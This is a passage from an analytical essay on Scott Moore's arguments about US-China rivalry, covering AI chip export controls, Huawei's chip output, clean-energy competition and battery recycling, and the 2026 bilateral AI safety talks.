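Liu went further and wrote that China's open-source models, which anyone can download, lead the world. Xinhua is a state outlet and the article cited no ranking for this claim, so the finding of parity is safer to use.

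Chinese firms have kept improving quickly, so Moore's concession that they would improve has held up better than his pessimism about breakthroughs. He never defined a breakthrough, so that claim has not clearly failed, but China is level with the G7 in AI models, which puts it much closer to the frontier than his essay suggested.

His explanation is also doubtful in the important case of Huawei. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025), a study of the company by a Washington think tank, attributes its recovery from American restrictions partly to support from the Chinese government, so Beijing's policies contributed to its progress. Political control may do more harm to original discovery than to catching up, where engineers already know what they are trying to build. If so, Washington could not count on Xi's politics to keep China behind in chips, because Chinese chipmaking is mostly catching up.

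### The case that controls preserved an American lead

The best evidence for the controls is how little computing power Huawei can produce compared with Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that cost about $6.4 billion. Its computing power equals that of about 81,000 H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit, and Epoch AI expects it to reach about 141,000 by early 2028.

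The site runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips. China has plenty of electricity but lacks chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, generously assumed that Huawei would produce 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's output would fall from about 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power to 2 percent, because Nvidia was growing faster and making better chips.

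Epoch AI traces the shortage to two causes. The first is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. The second is chip quality. Huawei cannot get beyond manufacturing processes that are several years old, and by 2028 Nvidia should get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte of memory. Together, the two gaps multiply to about 99 to 1, so Huawei would produce roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's computing power. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 percent.

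Washington restricts sales to China of high-bandwidth memory and the machines for making more advanced chips, so the shortages are where one would expect the controls to cause them. David Feith, in testimony for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said that China's chips were falling further behind "thanks in significant part" to American and allied controls. He noted that a recent Huawei chip, the Ascend 950PR, was still weaker than the H100.

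Chinese developers also behave as if the controls hinder them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training models, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

### The case that controls sped up self-reliance

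Early claims that the controls had beaten Huawei were wrong. *Hard Then, Harder Now* collects some of them, including descriptions of Huawei as "crippled" and "decimated". On 29 August 2023, a week before Moore spoke in Copenhagen, Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro and returned to the 5G phone market. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* explains that American controls had effectively shut the company out of that market by restricting its access to chips, design software and chipmaking equipment.

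The ITIF study goes further and argues that the controls made Huawei a stronger competitor. The company developed its own operating system and chips and bought equipment from other countries. Its share of the global telecoms equipment market rose from 32 percent in 2018 to 34 percent in 2024. American firms lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. ITIF concluded that Washington should apply export controls jointly with its allies or not at all, but it also wanted more countries to ban imports from Huawei.

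Huawei's gain of two points over six years shows that it survived the export controls, but not that they helped it, since it might have grown faster without them. Telecoms equipment is also a poor guide to AI, which depends much more on the most advanced chips.

Chinese AI companies offer more direct evidence, though much of it is unsettled. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If that is true, Chinese developers can already train very large models without Nvidia chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treated whether the claim is technically plausible as an open question. It also examined leaked remarks in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, compared Huawei's hardware with Nvidia's GB300.

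The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that Chinese developers also learned to do more with less hardware because it was scarce. The near-parity between Chinese and American models supports this. If China can build competitive models with a fraction of the computing power, an American lead in chips is worth less than it seems. But the article also acknowledges that the controls "undoubtedly bought time", which is what many supporters of the controls want.

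### What the record cannot separate

Nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls. Beijing adopted a national chip policy in 2014 and aimed to lead the world in every part of the supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. Washington began tightening its controls only in 2018. Some of China's progress since then would have happened anyway, though the controls may have sped it up by pushing customers who would otherwise have bought Nvidia chips toward Huawei. Nvidia would probably have stayed ahead for some years without the controls, so not all of its lead is due to them.

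The effect of the controls is still harder to measure because Chinese firms have smuggled American chips and rented them in foreign data centres. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, estimates that American computing capacity in 2027 will be about six or seven times what is available to Chinese firms. That gap is much smaller than the one between Huawei's and Nvidia's output, partly because Chinese firms still use so much American hardware. The record since 2022 therefore reflects leaky controls, and strict ones might have slowed China more or pushed it harder towards its own chips.

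Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, after reports about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2026), in *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls*, describes Huang's long effort to stay welcome in both Washington and Beijing so that Nvidia could keep selling to China.

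Days later the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips. The department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said it aimed to bring the rules on renting chips into line with those on shipping them. The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. It also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

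Rhodium Group modelled two future scenarios. In one, Washington enforces its controls strictly and withdraws licences to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. In the other, it makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent chips from American cloud companies. The table shows American computing capacity as a multiple of what Chinese firms would have.

| | Strict controls | Deals with Beijing |
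|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12 times | 7 times |
| 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 17 times | 5 times |
| 2030, if Chinese chip production grows quickly | 5 times | 3 times |

If strict controls have no effect on Chinese production, they widen the American lead in every case. But if they cause Chinese production to grow quickly, and it would have grown slowly under a looser policy, the American lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. Washington would then have given up years of sales only for a larger lead before 2030.

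That temporary lead could still be valuable. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many advocates of controls think this could soon give the leading country a decisive advantage, so the gap in 2027 would matter more than the gap in 2030. Huang and others expected more gradual progress and thought it was better to keep China dependent on American chips.

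Moore's point about entry barriers also bears on how fast China can build its own chips, which is uncertain. If the equipment and skills are as hard to acquire as he and Coplin suggested, China's chip production is more likely to grow slowly, and strict controls make the most difference when growth is slow. The argument is weaker if China's engineers learn faster than expected, as its biotech companies did after Moore's 2020 forecast.

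## AI and clean energy: where Moore wants cooperation and where he wants competition

Moore's book *China's Next Act* covers problems that the United States and China share, including climate change, pandemics and the risks of new technology. American officials usually treat climate change as an area for cooperation and technology as one for competition. In a ChinaFile interview about the book, Moore called this "approximately backwards". He thinks rivalry can speed up the spread of clean energy, while AI and biotechnology need far more cooperation than they get.

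In his online summary of *China's Next Act*, Moore writes that competition over clean technology can be good for the planet, but that "only cooperation can lower the risks of artificial intelligence" and similar technologies. The argument depends on how a race affects everyone else, though he does not put it quite this way. If the United States and China both spend heavily on better batteries, one will sell more, but the other can still buy cheaper ones, and both will burn less oil. A race to build powerful AI would give each a reason to cut corners on safety, and an accident could harm people in both countries.

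Moore still supports climate diplomacy. In his 2022 interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, he said the world would eventually need a binding treaty that cuts greenhouse gases and punishes countries that break it. His interviewer, the environmental policy scholar Angel Hsu, replied that such a treaty was "just not happening". Moore also wanted to use China's enormous factories to make clean technology as cheaply as possible, ideally with foreign designs or some profit for foreign firms. He thought politics was an obstacle to both.

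### Rules for AI

Moore has said less about AI than his thesis would lead readers to expect. He told the National Committee that, among emerging technologies, the book concentrates on biotechnology, and in both interviews he mentions AI's risks without saying which ones he means. The prospects for cooperation depend heavily on the risk. A criminal who uses an AI model to attack banks threatens both countries, so both governments gain from preventing such attacks. Better military AI helps one government at the other's expense, so rules for it are much harder to agree on.

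The shared danger has become easier to see since Moore wrote. Before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. It expected Chinese models to catch up soon, and warned that people could misuse such a model anywhere, regardless of where its developer was based.

Moore's most specific proposal concerns technical standards, the shared specifications that let equipment from different makers work together. A company can profit greatly if its designs become the standard. *China's Next Act*, a favourable review in Asian Review of Books, cites 5G as one of his examples. In 2018 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency under Chinese leadership, chose standards that benefited Huawei. But China also depends on foreign software, since most AI models run on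 TensorFlow and PyTorch, which Google and Facebook created.

In *What's next for China?*, an Oxford University Press blog post about the book, Moore recommends that the United States and its allies build networks on standards that include China but "prevent it from making the rules on its own terms".

This plan requires Washington to take part, and the Trump administration has been reluctant. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, predicted that the administration's dismissal of global AI governance would increase China's influence in international organisations, though those organisations might matter less. China has since launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, reports that some people in Washington see the new organisation as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition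 on AI supply chains. Moore warned in 2022 that the two countries' rules and standards could diverge, and rival institutions make that more likely.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

Moore's main example of useful competition is the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, which subsidised clean energy. President Biden justified it partly as a way to compete with China. Moore hoped for a cycle in which China, the United States, the EU and Germany all invest in the technology the world still needs in order to stop emitting carbon.

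Moore and Madeline Craig-Scheckman, a doctoral candidate at Northeastern University, describe the law's partial rollback in *Battling for Batteries*, a digest from Penn's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, many of the law's tax incentives came under review or began to disappear. The Trump administration kept supporting critical minerals such as lithium and nickel because it regards them as a matter of national security. Rivalry with China therefore protected support for mining better than support for clean energy. This is a serious problem for Moore's argument, because a government can choose to compete with China over minerals and let China win in electric cars.

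Rivalry can also make clean technology more expensive. Biden put a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric vehicles in 2024, and in 2025 Trump imposed tariffs totaling 54 percent on Chinese imports. Beijing retaliated with a 34 percent tariff and export controls on rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric cars and wind turbines. The two governments agreed that June to resume rare earth shipments. Competition in subsidies probably helps the climate, but Biden's record shows that a government that subsidizes clean technology may also shut out cheap foreign products.

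Moore's view of Chinese industrial policy seems to have softened. In 2022 he told Hsu that other countries could not simply copy how China had built its solar and wind industries, and he criticised China's forced technology transfer and intellectual property violations. In the later digest, he and Craig-Scheckman drew lessons from China's steady, well-timed support for batteries. The two positions are compatible, since a government can copy the timing of China's support without adopting the practices Moore criticised.

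### Batteries and recycling

Craig-Scheckman and Moore counted the government policies that affected lithium-ion batteries at any stage, from mining to disposal:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2010 | 15 | 3 |
| 2010 to 2020 | 8 | 20 |
| 2020 to 2025 | 50 | 24 |

The United States had more policies overall, yet Chinese firms dominate the battery industry. The count is a crude measure, since eight of the first 15 American policies were free trade agreements, and each counts as much as a huge subsidy programme. Craig-Scheckman and Moore put more weight on timing. China increased its support steadily as batteries became a mass-market product, while American support came in bursts, with the largest coming late. A123 Systems, an American battery maker with federal backing, went bankrupt, and the Chinese company Wanxiang bought it in 2013. In a 2025 study, Craig-Scheckman and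 Moore rated the American supply chain mostly medium to high risk and the Chinese one mostly low risk.

That April, Moore and Craig-Scheckman (2025) proposed a partial remedy in *We barely recycle any EV batteries*, an op-ed for The Hill. They wrote that Chinese firms control more than 70 percent of the world's battery manufacturing capacity. Making new batteries in the United States would probably take years and large subsidies, but American firms were already moving into recycling. Only 5 percent of lithium-ion batteries in the United States were recycled, compared with 99 percent of lead-acid car batteries. They suggested tax credits for recyclers, faster permits, and a minimum share of recycled minerals in the batteries that the federal government buys.

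Their aim was "to reduce rather than eliminate import dependence". Broad decoupling would shut out Chinese batteries and force American companies to replace every stage of the supply chain. Under the recycling plan, Americans could still buy cars with Chinese batteries, and the minerals would stay in the United States when the batteries wore out. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used similar language in November 2026, saying that the United States did not want to decouple: "We just need to de-risk" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But "de-risking" is a loose term, and an administration can apply it to high tariffs as easily as to recycling.

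Other research supports the plan's general direction. Dunn (2026), of the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Congress that recycled material could meet about 25 to 50 percent of future American demand for lithium in electric vehicles, and 40 to 50 percent for cobalt and nickel. Resources for the Future's *Resource Nationalism and the Resilience of Critical Mineral Supply Chains* recommends combining international cooperation with selective expansion at home.

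Moore and Craig-Scheckman were less convincing when they called recycling a "short-term solution" to mineral dependence, because recyclers must wait for batteries to wear out. If batteries last 12 years and sales grow by 15 percent a year, sales today would be about 5.4 times what they were when the batteries now wearing out were new. If each battery contained the same amount of each mineral, even perfect recycling would supply only about 19 percent of the minerals needed for new batteries. If sales stopped growing, recycling could eventually supply nearly all of them, so it helps most once the market has matured.

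Battery chemistry is another obstacle. Manufacturers are replacing nickel and cobalt with cheaper iron phosphate. David Klanecky, the head of the recycler Cirba Solutions, said in Michigan Public's *EV battery recycling has a math problem* (2026) that "there's really no value in recycling iron phosphate". The lithium in these batteries still has some value, but Cirba makes a profit only if it charges both the person handing over the battery and the buyer of the minerals. Tax credits could cover the shortfall, but at a higher cost to taxpayers than the op-ed implied.

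Someone must also turn the recovered minerals into new batteries. CSIS's *A New Phase for the U.S. Battery Industry* is more hopeful than the op-ed about factories, reporting that most forecasts suggest American cell and pack plants already planned or under construction could meet domestic demand by 2030. But the paper also projects large shortfalls in the components that go into cells. Unless American companies make more of those components, recyclers may have to sell some of their minerals abroad.

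### Working through universities, firms and cities

In the Oxford University Press post, Moore describes a strategy of "ring fencing", or protecting talks on a shared interest from disputes about everything else. Washington tried this with climate change, and it failed when Beijing suspended the talks in August 2022. Moore still thinks it can work for narrow technical subjects such as nuclear security. Elsewhere he would rely more on non-state contacts through universities, companies and NGOs, and on local governments.

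Moore argues that national governments cannot keep up with research in AI and biotechnology, so companies, laboratories and industry associations already set many of the norms. On climate, he sees room for local governments to work together, for instance on city electricity grids.

When Hsu asked for concrete recommendations for people still trying to work with Chinese partners, Moore mostly gave advice to governments. He wanted national governments, especially democracies, to coordinate better with local ones and to put more resources into doing so. While Moore worked at the State Department, it hosted the first US-China climate summit for local governments. He guessed that the department had never dealt with Wichita, Kansas, before. Diplomats used to presidential summits had to learn how to bring local officials from both countries together for a productive discussion.

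Susan Jakes, who interviewed Moore for ChinaFile, raised the objection that track-two dialogue achieves nothing unless national governments are open to the results. Moore largely agreed. He called the non-state route "a second-best option" and "no replacement for national-level dialogue", but said that people have to start wherever there is an opening.

The record of unofficial talks on AI safety partly supports each of them. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes several such talks, including a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University that produced a shared glossary of AI terms. They survived a political freeze that climate and arms-control channels did not. The essay attributes this to shared technical risks, close personal networks and the lack of an official scientific body on AI like the UN's climate panel. But the research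 rarely reached policymakers. These contacts may still have made later official talks easier, though it is hard to tell by how much.

Jakes also asked how the two countries could cooperate on technologies closely tied to their political values. Moore replied that universities, companies and local governments have their own interests and can cooperate too. This answers only part of the question, since national governments decide how to use AI for surveillance and censorship. A better reply is that some rules do not require shared values. Biden and Xi did not have to change their countries' politics to agree in November 2024 that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, an agreement described in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026).

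Another objection is that Chinese companies cannot act independently of the Communist Party. Moore told Jakes that American policymakers wrongly speak of the two as one entity, when technology firms "have very different interests" from the Party's. He conceded that the Party is more powerful and "holds trump cards". Jack Ma's experience shows that a firm's separate interests may count for little in a dispute. For instance, a Chinese AI company might want common safety tests so that it could sell abroad, but Beijing could forbid it from sharing the results.

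### Reviews of the book

The Asian Review of Books' reviewer accepted most of Moore's programme, including his advice to encourage trade and research ties while protecting a handful of "keystone" technologies, and found his examples a strong case that decoupling would be enormously costly. The reviewer also valued his attention to trade-offs, such as the choice Western governments may face between cheap solar power and stronger pressure over human rights. Xinjiang, where China represses the Uyghurs, supplies half of the world's polysilicon, a vital material for solar panels.

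Academic reviewers also thought that shared problems deserved more attention, but they criticized Moore for, among other things, usually treating China as a single actor despite decades of scholarship on its competing ministries, provinces and state-owned companies. The criticism is awkward for Moore because he told ChinaFile that Americans have a "reductionist view" of China, and his case for non-state channels depends on differences within the country.

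Another criticism was that Moore plays down China's military build-up and its threats to Taiwan. He told ChinaFile that sustainability and technology would shape any crisis over Taiwan. Even if he is right, military power could matter more.

### Official talks in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Sun's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed to an AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, according to Zhu's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026), and officials held the first round in September. During Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They scheduled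 another round of AI talks for November.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

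Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This appears to go further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but Bessent also described it more narrowly, as a rule for "major" military operations. At the summit, Trump opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

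These talks support Moore's view that the two governments would need to discuss AI risk. They fit less well with his 2022 expectation that official relations would probably keep worsening and leave universities and companies with much of the work. Some of the motives for the talks are competitive. Former American officials argue in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. By Moore's definition, talking in order to gain more than the other side is competition. Such talks may last longer because they do not depend on goodwill, but they also give each government a reason to hide its problems.

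The AI dialogue is also not ring-fenced. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it takes place within the two countries' trade consultations, so a breakdown over trade could end it, as the dispute over Taiwan ended the climate talks in 2022. So far it has withstood some pressure. The Commerce Department moved to restrict the renting of advanced chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, but by Bessent's account the two leaders still reached their understanding on military AI. Washington can evidently restrict chips and discuss AI safety at the same time, so Moore's case for cooperation on AI is not by itself a case against chip controls.

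The wider agreement on scientific cooperation, which dates from 1979, has narrowed. It lapsed in August 2024, and that December the two governments extended it until August 2029. American officials said the new version covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI.
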